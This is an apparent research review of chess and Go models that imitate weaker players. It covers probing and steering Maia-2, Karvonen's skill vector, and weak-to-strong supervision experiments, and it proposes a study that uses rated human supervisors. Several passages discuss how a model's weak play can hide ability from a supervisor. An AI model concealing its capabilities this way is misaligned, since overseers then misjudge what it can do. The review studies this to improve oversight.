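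Giving Matilda the results of a KataGo search improved its predictions of professionals' moves by about 2%, measured by the average of −log p, and made no measurable difference for amateurs. The contrast between the two groups is uncertain because their searches followed different procedures. The gain for professionals was about the same in the games from 2014–15, which came from official tournaments before any program could beat the top professionals. Those players cannot have been copying a superhuman engine, so at least in Go, search seems to improve predictions of experts because experts calculate. Carlson's amateurs are all 5 dan or stronger, so these results don't show how well the network predicts beginners and ordinary club players, the people an experimenter would most want as weak supervisors.

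## When a model plays like a weak player, what does it still know?

When Maia-2 predicts a low-rated player's blunder, its internal calculations still contain most of the information about threats, forks and pins that researchers have looked for. The rating seems mainly to change how that information affects the choice of move. The evidence comes from *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), which examines whether a model imitating a novice has less knowledge available or has the same knowledge and doesn't use it.

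If a system is imitating someone weaker, a supervisor who sees only its behaviour may conclude that it can't do things it would do under another instruction. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) describes two students, one who passes a test by cheating and one who knows the material but fails because of anxiety. Language model researchers usually look for the equivalent of cheating, but rarely consider that a poor result might hide real ability.

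### Positions where the rating makes the difference

Jiao and colleagues began with positions from Lichess games that Stockfish had evaluated. They ran Maia-2 on each position at all eleven rating levels, from below 1100 to 2000 and above, always giving both players the same rating. They kept the transitional positions, where the predicted move changes once as the rating rises, from a worse move to Stockfish's best move. From these 2.28 million positions, they selected the 1,147,280 where Maia-2 predicts a blunder at the lowest level. The board and the model's weights are the same at every level, so only the rating can explain the change of move.

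Because of this selection, Maia-2's first choice in the final set is never the best move at the lowest level and always the best move at the highest. The researchers report 14.4% accuracy for ratings below 1200, but that band combines the lowest level with the 1100–1199 level. All of the correct answers must come from the 1100–1199 level, where accuracy is therefore about 29%. These figures don't describe how Maia-2 plays in general.

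The set also leaves out every position that Maia-2 gets wrong at all ratings, and these seem the most likely to require knowledge that the model really lacks. Only about 22% of the positions in Tang and colleagues' sample were transitional, even without the requirement of a blunder.

### Reading chess concepts from the model

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a fact from a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. For a chess concept such as "White has a pinned knight", the probe calculates

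p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·z + b)))

where z is a list of 1,024 activations, w is a list of weights, b is a constant and p is the probability that the concept is present. Researchers fit w and b on positions where they know the answer, then test the probe on others. A weighted sum can't do much chess analysis by itself, so high accuracy suggests that the network has already done most of the work.

Jiao and colleagues tested 172 concepts. For each of the 64 squares and each side, one concept is whether a piece there has more attackers than defenders, which makes 128. Another 17 are forks and pins, four concern danger to a king or queen, and 23 describe features such as a pair of bishops or control of an open file. A program can label all of them from the current board without any search. They are also relevant to the blunders, since in 93.6% of the selected positions the move predicted at high ratings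 dealt with at least one applicable concept that the move predicted at low ratings did not.

Each concept and rating level had its own probe after each of the two layers in which Maia-2 uses the rating. Positions with and without the concept were equally common, so guessing would score 50%. The probes averaged 96.0% accuracy after the first layer and 95.9% after the second. For a typical concept, the standard deviation of accuracy across rating levels was only 0.57 percentage points. If Maia-2 blundered at low ratings because it lacked these concepts, the probes should have been much less accurate at those ratings.

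Separate probes could succeed at every level even if the model stored the information differently at each one, so Jiao and colleagues also tested each probe on the other levels without refitting it. Probes fitted at the highest level scored about 93% on activations from the lowest. The rating changes the activations a little, but a probe fitted to expert play can still recover most of the same facts when the model imitates a beginner.

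Maia-2's design makes this result less surprising. The rating enters only after the first network has processed the board, so for a given position that network's output is identical at all ratings. The later layers add to this output rather than replace it, so they would have to cancel information already there to lose a concept at low ratings.

Maia-3 would be a harder test, because Monroe and colleagues attach both ratings to every square at the input, so the model could in principle skip an analysis that a weak player would not make. In *When does a chess transformer see a knight fork?*, Litman (2026) traced how the smallest Maia-3 arrives at a fork of king and queen, and found that the move's score usually jumps after the attention step in the sixth of eight layers. But he ran the model only at a rating of 2700. Repeating the analysis at lower ratings would show whether the jump comes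 later or not at all.

The other limit is that all 172 concepts describe the board as it stands, while much of chess skill is seeing several moves ahead. A beginner may notice that a knight is under attack and still miss that defending it loses the queen. Jiao and colleagues leave such planning to future work because it needs measures that a program can't simply read off the board.

The answer may differ for broader judgements. Earlier probes by Tang and colleagues could read facts such as who has two bishops equally well at all ratings, but they read Stockfish's overall evaluation of the position better as the rating rose. They also read that evaluation less well after the layers that use the rating than before them. Maia-2 may therefore actually have less information available about who is winning when it imitates a weak player.

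### Recovering the better move

A probe is an outside classifier, so it may extract a fact that could not have led the model to a better move. Jiao and colleagues therefore retrained only Maia-2's output layer, which multiplies the final 1,024 activations by a table of weights to give each move a score. The activations at each rating stayed the same, so the new layer, which contained 8.2% of the model's parameters, could only weigh the existing information differently.

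They trained a separate output layer for each of the 71 concepts that had enough suitable positions. In a second experiment, they left the output layer unchanged and amplified the activations associated with each concept. The table gives the share of test positions in which the model's first choice was the best move.

| Rating given to Maia-2 | Original model | Random features amplified | Concept features amplified | Output layer retrained |
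|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

Retraining removed most of the difference between ratings. At the levels where the original model had missed the best move, the share of blunders fell from 52.5% to 8.0%. The average loss in win probability fell from 15 percentage points to under 3.

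Jiao and colleagues also tested whether the new layers had simply learned to correct the low-rated activations in their training data. They trained another set of layers on activations from the highest rating level only, and these still scored 80.0% in the lowest band.

The gain could also have come from the new layers getting better at chess in general, rather than from knowledge the model already had. To check, the researchers tested each layer on positions chosen for other concepts. On average, the layers did worse on these positions than the original model at every rating above 1200, so they had not learned to play better in general.

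But a layer that works for only one concept may succeed partly because of a hint. Suppose the concept is a poorly defended enemy piece on e5. Jiao and colleagues trained and tested the layer for that concept only on positions where such a piece exists, the best move deals with it, and the move Maia-2 predicts at its lowest rating setting does not. A layer could do well on this test by raising the score of every capture on e5, just as a beginner would find more good moves if someone said "look at e5" before each one.

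Playing well depends heavily on deciding which of several threats matters most, and here the experimenters made that decision when they sorted the positions. The 82.8% therefore measures how well the model can act on a concept once someone has picked the right one. It would help to know how well a layer performs when the threat is present but the best move doesn't involve it, or how a single layer trained on all the concepts would score.

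### Turning up a concept

The second experiment, feature steering, changes the activations themselves. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a much longer list of features, nearly all zero for any one input. Jiao and colleagues trained one with 16,384 features on Maia-2's activations. For each concept, they found the features that best indicated its presence, multiplied up to 20 of them by a factor between 2 and 20, and converted the result back into activations.

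Amplifying concept features raised accuracy in the lowest band to 42.7%. The selection guarantees that the original model is always wrong in that band, so any disturbance could only help, but amplifying random features raised accuracy to just 16.3%. Amplification multiplies a feature's activation, so it can only strengthen features that were already active. The result is therefore good evidence that the low-rated activations contained something useful.

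Steering barely changed the model's measured knowledge. The accuracy of probes trained beforehand rose by 0.86 percentage points on average. The method still depends on the experimenters, who chose which concept to amplify and tuned the strength separately for each concept and rating.

### When nobody tells the model how well to play

Maia-2 receives a rating as an input, but Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, studied two models that had to infer the players' skill from the game. The models had 25 million and 50 million parameters and were trained only to predict the next character in 16 million Lichess games written as text.

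A linear probe on the larger model correctly identified what was on a given square 99.6% of the time, although the model was never given a board. Another probe correctly classified a player as rated below 1550 or above 2050 in 90.5% of games. The same kind of probe reached 69.3% on a network with random weights, because even random calculations preserve some information about the input. Training therefore accounts for about 21 percentage points of the 90.5%.

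Karvonen then used this information to change how the model played. He averaged its activations over 2,000 games by strong players and over 2,000 games by weak ones, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result is a skill vector, v, which he added to the model's activations x:

x′ = x + αv

The number α sets the strength of the edit, and a negative α pushes towards weaker play. Each version of the model played 5,000 games against Stockfish's lowest setting, which is rated roughly 1300. In half of the conditions, the games began after 20 random moves. A draw counts as half a win in the scores.

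| Model and starting position | Unedited | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million parameters, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 50 million parameters, random start | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 25 million parameters, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 25 million parameters, random start | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The games that began with twenty random moves are the most informative. Those moves look like terrible play, so a model that predicts how the game will continue should predict more of it. Karvonen's probe did classify 99.4% of 4,000 such games as low-skill. Adding the skill vector multiplied the larger model's score by 2.6, so part of its poor result came from its estimate of the players rather than a limit on its ability. The vector helped much less from a normal start. Karvonen suggests that the models had little unused ability there,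 since the average player in the training games was already better than they were.

The drop after subtracting the vector is weaker evidence, because damaging almost any part of a network makes it play worse. Karvonen found, however, that the edited models still made legal moves more than 98% of the time.

A supervisor who tested the larger model only after random openings would have recorded a score of 16.7% and greatly underestimated its ability, even though nobody had asked these models to play badly.

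### How much is visible from outside

Jiao and colleagues score only Maia-2's first choice and ignore the probabilities of the other moves. This can make the model's knowledge look more hidden than it is, because it may give the right move a substantial probability even when its first choice is wrong. In one puzzle that Tang and colleagues describe, the right move is immediate checkmate. At a rating of 1100, Maia-2's first choice is wrong, but the model still gives the checkmate a probability of 0.22, which rises to 0.45 at 1900.

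Players with the same rating choose different moves, so a model that predicts them well has to give some probability to the right move. Predicting weak players accurately can therefore take more chess knowledge than any one of them has.

A similar check on a language model found that most of its apparently hidden knowledge was already in its output. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a small model whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from some premises. Half of them did, but the model answered yes every time. A probe on its activations scored a randomly chosen valid conclusion higher than an invalid one 96% of the time. The model's preference for "yes" over "no" was stronger for the valid conclusion 89% of the time. Requiring a stronger preference before counting an answer as yes raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, without using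 the activations.

Output probabilities don't always reveal this much. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's knowledge of a question as the share of pairs of correct and incorrect answers in which the correct one scores higher. It tested three language models on about 1,700 factual questions. Scores from a probe showed on average 40% more knowledge than the best scores based on output probabilities, though the figure was 57% for one model and only 14% for another. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer first even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. Villuri and colleagues urge caution about probes in this kind of test because they found that visible features of a written answer can predict its correctness just as well.

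Readable information may also have little influence on what a model does. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a language model find its way through a small grid with a key and a locked door. In three cases they describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction, then walked into the wall. A probe could read the model's situation from its activations, but editing those activations gave the researchers only limited control over its moves. Feature steering worked better in Maia-2. It therefore helps show that the information influences the model's moves, which the chess probes alone could not show.

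Maia-2 predicts blunders because its training rewards it for doing so. Its rating input has also been tested against how people at that level play, whereas the effect of telling a language model to "act like a beginner" would still have to be measured. Jiao and colleagues do not claim that language models adjust their skill as Maia-2 does, or that weak answers are a sign of deliberate concealment. To repeat the experiment on a language model, researchers would need a reliable scale of proficiency and a separate way to establish what the model knows.

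## Can a strong model learn more than its weak teachers know?

Chess experiments have found two ways a strong model can outperform the weaker teachers whose labels it learned from. A model with a lot of earlier training may already have most of the knowledge it needs, so even faulty labels are enough to show it which task to do. A model that starts with no knowledge can outperform every one of its teachers if they make different mistakes, because the mistakes partly cancel out. Neither method works reliably, and nobody seems to have tested the case that matters most for oversight, in which people of known skill supervise a model that already plays better than they do.

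### The weak-to-strong procedure

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied how people might supervise a superhuman model. They used a small language model to stand in for the people and a larger one to stand in for the superhuman model. To create the weak supervisor, they fine-tuned the small model, which means they continued its training on examples of one task, with the correct answers. The weak supervisor then answered new questions, and its answers, right or wrong, became the weak labels.

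The researchers fine-tuned the larger model, called the student, only on those labels. They also fine-tuned a second copy of the larger model on correct answers. That copy's score is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the student could do with perfect supervision. All three models took the same test, graded against correct answers.

The main result is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

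Suppose the weak supervisor solves 30% of the test puzzles, the student solves 45%, and the strong ceiling is 80%. The student has gained 15 of a possible 50 percentage points, so the PGR is 0.3. A PGR of 0 means the student matched its supervisor, a negative PGR means it did worse, and a PGR of 1 means the weak labels worked as well as correct ones.

PGR can be misleading when the ceiling is close to the supervisor's score. If the ceiling were 35%, a student that solved 33% would have a PGR of 0.6, but on a test of 500 puzzles its three-point gain would be within the margin of error. PGR also doesn't account for the student's ability before training. A student that solves 50% of the puzzles before training on the labels and 45% afterwards still gets a PGR of 0.3.

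### The chess puzzles

Burns and colleagues ran the chess experiment with Lichess puzzles and a series of models related to GPT-4. Each model received the moves that led to a puzzle position and had to write the first move of the solution. The supervisors trained on 50,000 puzzles and labelled another 50,000 for the students, and the test had 5,000. Each label was the move to which the supervisor assigned the highest probability (sampling at temperature 0).

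The PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 0.4 when supervisor and student were closer in size. For a given supervisor, the PGR fell as the student grew, whereas on language tasks it rose. Larger students had higher ceilings, but after training on weak labels they scored hardly any better than smaller students, so they recovered a smaller share of the gap.

Some students with very weak supervisors solved fewer puzzles than the same models did without fine-tuning. The chess games in the models' original training data were all between players rated 1800 or higher. The supervisors' labels seem to have made these models worse at something they could already do. Copying is not the whole explanation, because larger students agreed with their supervisors less often than smaller ones did.

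A careful supervisor might label only the puzzles they are sure of. Burns and colleagues tested a version of this by training models on correct answers to puzzles rated below a cutoff, which they varied from 800 to 1300. The models improved on average, and the gains often extended to puzzles rated 1500 or higher. But on puzzles rated above 2000, they did about as well as models without fine-tuning, or slightly worse.

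### Taking several small steps

The PGR was high for small gaps and low for large ones, so the researchers tried closing a large gap in stages, a method called bootstrapping. They placed two models of intermediate size between the weak supervisor and the largest student. The supervisor labelled puzzles for the smaller intermediate model, which labelled new puzzles for the larger one, which then labelled puzzles for the largest student.

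An invented example shows why this can help. Suppose the supervisor solves 30% of the puzzles, and the three larger models have ceilings of 45%, 60% and 80%. If the supervisor trains the largest model directly with a PGR of 0.1, that model solves 35%. If each model instead supervises the next larger one with a PGR of 0.4, the three models solve 36%, 46% and 59%. The benefit depends on the PGR staying about as high at each step.

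In the experiment, bootstrapping helped the largest students most. Accuracy kept rising with student size, whereas it had levelled off under direct supervision. The method helped little on language tasks, where larger gaps between teacher and student had not lowered the PGR.

### What newer models do with weak chess labels

*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) reports a similar experiment on Lichess puzzles with two families of open language models, OLMo2 and Qwen3, using the smallest model in each family as the teacher. The PGR in the table compares training on unfiltered weak labels with training on correct ones.

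| Teacher and student | Teacher | Student, weak labels | Student, filtered weak labels | Student, correct labels | PGR, unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2, 1B to 7B | 28.5% | 37.0% | 41.2% | 52.9% | 0.35 |
| OLMo2, 1B to 13B | 28.5% | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% | 0.38 |
| Qwen3, 0.6B to 4B | 6.9% | 27.0% | 35.4% | 36.3% | 0.68 |
| Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | 6.9% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% | 0.95 |

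The Qwen3 teacher solved only 6.9% of the puzzles, yet the largest student trained on its labels did almost as well as a copy trained on correct answers. One reason may be that all of these models scored 0% before fine-tuning, so part of what they learned was probably how to answer in the required form, which even wrong labels can teach. Another may be that a chess position usually offers dozens of wrong moves. If a teacher's mistakes are spread among them, the right move can still be more common than any single wrong move, even when most labels are wrong. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so when most labels are wrong, that answer is the most common one.

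The filtered labels come from a trust function, a small network that uses the teacher's activations to estimate whether the teacher's answer is correct. Keeping only the most trusted answers produced a training set that was about 95% correct. The largest Qwen3 student then solved 44.1% of the puzzles, more than the copy trained on correct answers, for a PGR of 1.13. The strong ceiling therefore depends on which puzzles the training set contains and is not a true upper limit.

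The filter tended to choose easier puzzles, but this does not explain the result for the largest student. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues matched the difficulty of the filtered set without filtering for correctness, that student solved only 35.9%. The answer key also had some errors, but they were not the main source of the gain. Most of the trusted moves that the key marked wrong led to checkmate. Replacing all the trusted moves marked wrong with the official answers lowered the score only slightly, to 43.6%, so most of the benefit came from the choice of puzzles.

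Bootstrapping through intermediate Qwen3 models raised the largest student's score from 38.1% to 39.1% with unfiltered labels, and from 44.1% to 48.2% with filtered ones. The improvement with unfiltered labels was small because direct supervision had already brought the student close to its ceiling. But the filter has to learn from puzzles with known answers, and a supervisor of a superhuman system may have few of those.

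### When weak supervision works

Too many labels seem to be a problem, as well as too few. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) found that larger language models outperformed the smaller models that taught them only when training data was limited. With enough data, the student matched its teacher. This makes sense, because a larger model can represent everything a smaller one does, including its mistakes. The Maia networks, each trained on millions of games, reproduced many of the mistakes typical of their rating bands. Their designers wanted this, but an overseer would want to avoid it.

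Too few labels can also cause failure. In *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, Wu and Sahai (2025) studied a simplified mathematical model in which the teacher's labels are barely better than chance. They proved that as the number of labels grows, the student can go from guessing to almost perfect accuracy. Their student always has many more features than training examples, so the proof doesn't cover a student with enough data to copy the teacher completely.

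The pattern of mistakes can matter as much as their number. Burns and colleagues compared two kinds of weak labels with the same accuracy on a set of science questions. The student did little better than the teacher when it could easily reproduce the teacher's errors, but much better when the errors were random, because they had no pattern to learn. In a more extreme test on language tasks, they wrote the supervisor's answer into each question so that the student could easily copy it, and the average PGR fell from about 0.2 to almost zero.

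*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) traces weak-to-strong generalization to examples that contain both an easy pattern, which the teacher can use, and a hard one that only the student can recognize. In chess, a position might have an undefended queen that is also the target of a deep combination. A beginner labels it correctly because the queen is free, and a strong student might learn the combination from that label. It could then find similar combinations where nothing is free. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) describes a similar mechanism in theory, in which the student gets the easy features from its teacher and the hard ones from its own earlier training.

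Differences between teacher and student may help too. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), students gained more when their answers were less similar to the supervisor's (the correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85). Much of this was because less similar pairs also tended to differ more in accuracy, and the correlation fell to −0.35 after the researchers controlled for that. If the remaining effect also holds for human supervisors, they could be more useful than small models of equal accuracy, because their answers are probably less similar to the student's.

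There is less agreement on how good the teacher must be. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes from theory and experiments that the teacher needs to be accurate on new examples and well calibrated, meaning its confidence matches how often it is right. This seems to conflict with Wu and Sahai's nearly random teacher, but their proof assumes a very large number of labels and a particularly favorable relationship between the information available to the two models.

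None of these findings lets a supervisor predict that a student will generalize well. The research group EleutherAI found the effect on all 21 language datasets where there was room for improvement, but almost none of its attempts to strengthen it worked consistently. It concluded that anyone relying on weak supervision would still need some trustworthy answers to check the result. In chess, an engine can provide those answers.

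### Outplaying everyone in the training data

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained language models with 50 million parameters from scratch on human Lichess games written as text. Each of three models learned only from games by players rated up to a cap, which was 1000, 1300 or 1500. This is a different team from the one behind Allie, and their models, called ChessFormer, are unrelated to the 2026 Chessformer design behind Maia-3.

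The researchers estimated each model's rating from 300 games against three levels of Stockfish. When the models nearly always played their most probable move, those with caps of 1000 and 1300 reached ratings of around 1500, higher than any player whose games they had learned from. The model with a cap of 1500 did not exceed its cap.

The researchers explain the improvement as a majority vote. A model trained to predict the moves of many players learns how often each move occurs. Sampling at a low temperature then favours the most common moves. At temperature τ, a move with original probability p gets a new probability of

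p^(1/τ) / Σ p_j^(1/τ)

where the sum covers all moves j. At τ = 1 the probabilities don't change, and as τ approaches 0 the most common move takes all of the probability.

Suppose each player has a 40% chance of finding the right move in some position. In one case, the other 60% is spread evenly over six mistakes. In the other, 50% of players fall into the same trap and 10% make some other mistake. The table shows how often the model finds the right move in each case.

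| Temperature | Six different mistakes | A shared trap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 38% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

The right move wins the vote when the players' mistakes differ, even if most players miss it, but when most of the mistakes are the same, that mistake wins and the model does worse than a typical player. Zhang and colleagues also proved that sampling at τ = 1 cannot beat the best player if every player is equally likely to supply the move in any given position, because the model's expected result is then the average of the players' results.

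Most of the benefit came from a small number of positions. For the model with a cap of 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to nearly 0 raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five points in some positions. This fits how weak players usually lose, by playing reasonably until they make one serious mistake. It may also explain why the weakest Maia networks seem to outplay the people they imitate.

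To explain why the third model did not pass its cap, Zhang and colleagues measured how varied the players' choices were in positions that had occurred more than 100 times. Variety fell as the rating cap rose. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that the difference between 1500-rated and 2000-rated players is not just random errors. At 1500, more of the mistakes may come from things that most players at that level don't understand.

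This explanation is plausible, but three models are not much evidence for it, and the measure of variety mainly covers openings and endings. All three models also ended up at roughly the same strength, so the limit may have come from the models themselves, which were small and had to work out the position from a list of moves.

A later experiment supports the general idea. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented a large set of facts and simulated experts who each knew some of them and had random false beliefs about the rest. A model that learned from 100 experts, each of whom knew only 20% of the facts, answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0, but at temperature 1 its accuracy stayed close to a single expert's.

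Abreu and colleagues note that real people often share misconceptions, so a vote among them may fail. A model can still do well if people comment mostly on what they know, because right answers then become more common in the data. This might happen in chess if players who understand a certain type of endgame steer towards it more often. A model may also combine facts from different experts when no single expert knew them all. In the chess experiment, however, the researchers claim only that the model removed errors. They say this is not evidence that a model can find solutions that human experts could not.

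### An experiment with rated people as supervisors

No published study appears to have used rated players' moves as weak labels for a stronger, already trained model. The OpenAI experiment used models as supervisors. Burns and colleagues suggested using third graders as supervisors in future work, and Uzunoğlu and colleagues also list noisy human labels as a next step. The transcendence experiment did use rated players, but its models had no prior chess knowledge for the labels to bring out.

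A general language model may not be a suitable student, because it may not be much better at chess than the people who supervise it. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) tests models on 100 new positions that each have a single best move. When Epoch AI published the test in December 2025, no leading model solved as many as 40% of them. Five people rated between 1700 and 2400 each tried about 20 of the puzzles and solved between 40% and 75%. Newer models have probably improved, but an experimenter should check that the student is stronger than its supervisors. The test should also be long, because a player rated 2265 solved 50% and one rated 2035 solved 75%, a difference that could easily be luck with so few puzzles.

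Language models may also rely on positions they have seen before. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) found that language models play decently in familiar positions, but those without extra reasoning choose moves almost at random in unfamiliar ones. Leela Chess Zero would be a useful second student, because it is far stronger than any human supervisor and its skill does not come from human games.

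The experimenter could recruit players from several rating bands, for example around 1000, 1400 and 1800, and ask all of them to choose a move in the same positions. Moves from the Lichess archive would be much cheaper. But players at different levels reach different positions, and most positions occur only once, so differences between the bands could come from the positions instead of the players. The experimenter could also combine the two, using the archive for the main training set and recruited players to check that the results hold on shared positions.

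For each rating band, the student would train on the players' moves and then take a test of new positions. Players from the same band would take the same test, and their average score would be the weak supervisor's score in the PGR. An engine would supply the correct answers. To reduce errors in the answer key, the test could include only positions where the best move's win probability is at least 10 percentage points higher than the second-best move's. Any other checkmate should also count as correct.

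Copies of the same student with other training labels would help explain the result.

| Training labels | What the comparison would measure |
|---|---|
| The engine's best moves | The strong ceiling |
| Random legal moves | How much the student gains from learning the answer format |
| Correct moves, with random errors added until they are as accurate as the players | How much harm comes from the pattern in human mistakes |
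| Maia-3's predicted moves for the same rating | Whether a model can replace human supervisors |
| Moves from all rating bands mixed together | Whether the student can benefit from the better players without knowing who they are |

The comparison with random errors may be the most informative. If students learn much less from human labels than from equally accurate labels with random errors, tests with artificial noise overestimate how well human supervision works. For the mixed labels, the experimenter could try a method from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), in which the student learns how much weight to give each of several teachers. In the paper's tests, the student usually gave the most weight to the best teacher, without any information about which one was best.

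A student could also outperform its supervisors through majority voting alone. To separate this effect from prior knowledge, the experimenter could train a new network from scratch on the same human labels. If that network beat the players, its advantage would come from voting and whatever else it could learn from the labels. If the pretrained student did better still, the difference would be evidence that it was using what it already knew. As another check, the experimenter could use labels from a single player, so that no other players could outvote that person's regular mistakes.

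Several details could spoil the experiment:

- The student should see only the position, at least in the main version. A student that sees the earlier moves might recognize weak players, as Karvonen's models did, and continue to play like them.
- The student should take the test before any training. If it scores lower afterwards, the labels have hidden some of its ability, even if the PGR is positive.
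- The number of labels and the length of training should be fixed in advance and then varied, because a student may first improve and later begin to copy its supervisors' mistakes. Stopping at the best point would require the correct answers that the supervisors are supposed to lack.
- Different engines should provide the ceiling's training labels and the answer key. Otherwise the ceiling could gain from learning one engine's habits.
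- Moves made in time trouble, declared bots and known cheats should be removed from the archive data. An undetected cheat rated 1000 would supply some labels of superhuman quality.

The test would also need to be fairly large. With 5,000 positions, a student's score of 45% has a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. This adds an error of about 0.03 to the PGR if the ceiling is 50 points above the supervisors, but about 0.14 if it is 10 points above them. The larger error could hide a real difference between two rating bands.

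## What makes a strong player a good partner for a weaker one?

One way to combine a strong model with weaker players is to train it on their moves. Another is to have them share a game. A weak partner can easily ruin a winning position that requires exact play, so the strong player may do better to choose a slightly inferior move that the partner knows how to follow up. Researchers call the ability to choose such moves skill-compatibility. In simulated games, programs with this ability beat teams led by a much stronger engine, but only if they can predict the weak player's mistakes fairly well.

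### Human-computer teams in chess

Garry Kasparov, then the world's top player, introduced "advanced chess" in 1998 with a match in which both players could consult a computer. Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, recalls that he drew the match 3–3 with Veselin Topalov, whom he had beaten 4–0 without computers a month earlier. The computers had cancelled out his advantage in calculation.

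In 2005, the Playchess website hosted a freestyle tournament, which allowed any combination of people and computers. About 50 teams from twenty countries entered the qualifier, according to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament*, and grandmasters and leading computer teams joined in the next stage. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reported that two Hydra machines, which ran on special chess hardware with 16 and 32 processors, went out early. Two amateurs with three computers won the tournament, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005). The amateurs had US ratings of 1685 and 1398, and they beat several teams of strong grandmasters.

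In an interview with Communications of the ACM, Kasparov concluded that a weak human with a machine and a better process beats a strong human with a machine and an inferior process. *The Sore Loser and the Supercomputer*, in strategy+business, quotes his explanation that the amateurs were skilled at getting their computers to look deeply into positions. That may be right, but one knockout tournament can't establish a general law, and nobody measured how much of the result came from the amateurs' methods rather than their computers or luck.

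By June 2007, a 32-processor computer playing without human help had come first among 112 participants in the stage before the finals of a freestyle chess tournament, according to ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007). Engines have become much stronger since then. The Spectator Australia's *Man and machine* (2025) reported that an engine tuned to start without a knight beat Hikaru Nakamura, the world number two, 14–2 in online blitz in 2025.

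Correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and may use engines, offers some evidence on whether a human still adds anything. Jon Edwards won the 32nd world championship, where 119 of the 136 games were draws. In the next final, the first 126 games to finish were all draws. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards describes how difficult it has become to win at this level. But Edwards (2023) rejects the idea that anyone could draw with these players by running Stockfish on a laptop. He argues that an engine may evaluate a good sacrifice correctly only after a person makes it examine the consequences, and that this takes a huge amount of human time.

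The draws don't show whether the human helps, because if both sides have good engines and good play leads to a draw, a useful human and a useless one will both draw. A better test would be a long match between experienced correspondence players using an engine and the same engine running unattended on the same hardware. No such match seems to have been published.

*Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) used simulations to study whether a weaker partner's suggestions are worth having. The Maia network for ratings around 1900 stood in for the human, and its partner was a version of Leela. When the two suggested different moves, a "manager" chose between them. In the first simulations, Leela was about as strong as Maia, and the team played a weak version of Stockfish.

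| Who chose the moves | Score against the weak Stockfish |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 35% |
| Maia alone | 40% |
| A stronger Stockfish, comparing the two suggestions | 48–50% |
| A network trained on the team's results | 54% |
| An "oracle" that could simulate the rest of the game | 80% |

Letting the Stockfish manager search more deeply barely helped, although at its deepest setting it would have scored 94% playing the games itself. Shoresh and Loewenstein suggest that this is because it evaluated each suggestion as if a very strong player would make all the later moves, when in fact Maia or Leela would. The trained network did better without seeing the suggested moves, because it had learned which player to choose in which positions.

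The researchers then gave Maia stronger partners. With a moderately stronger Leela, both managers still did better than Leela alone, but with the two strongest versions only the oracle did. The oracle seldom chose Maia's move, which suggests that a small number of decisions made most of the difference. However, it had access to the opponent's exact replies, so it could pick whichever suggestion happened to work in that game. A human partner doesn't have that information, so the oracle's score is probably a poor guide to what a person could add to a modern engine.

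### Pair Go

There is much less evidence from Go. In pair Go, two partners take turns making their team's moves. DeepMind (2017) announced a game in which two Chinese professionals would each partner with a copy of its program AlphaGo, so that they could learn together. Gu Li's team played Black against Lian Xiao's. According to the online encyclopedia Surf Wiki, Gu Li's AlphaGo proposed resigning after move 198, but he refused, and they lost 22 moves later.

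The game gives an example of partners disagreeing, but it can't show whether AlphaGo adapted to its partners or would have done better alone, because both teams had the same program and played only one game. *PFML-based Semantic BCI Agent for Game of Go Learning and Prediction* (2019) describes three more games, in which a 7 dan amateur and a robot running an open-source Go program played as partners against the same program. In one game, she could see the robot's predicted moves before choosing her own. These games were also demonstrations, and there appears to be no controlled study of human-AI teams in Go.

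### Two ways to share a game

*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) reports the most thorough experiments on skill-compatibility. Each team had a strong program and a weak one, normally Maia 1100, which imitates people rated about 1100 on Lichess, roughly the 20th percentile there. The opposing team's strong player was a version of Leela that the researchers estimate at about 3050, well above any human.

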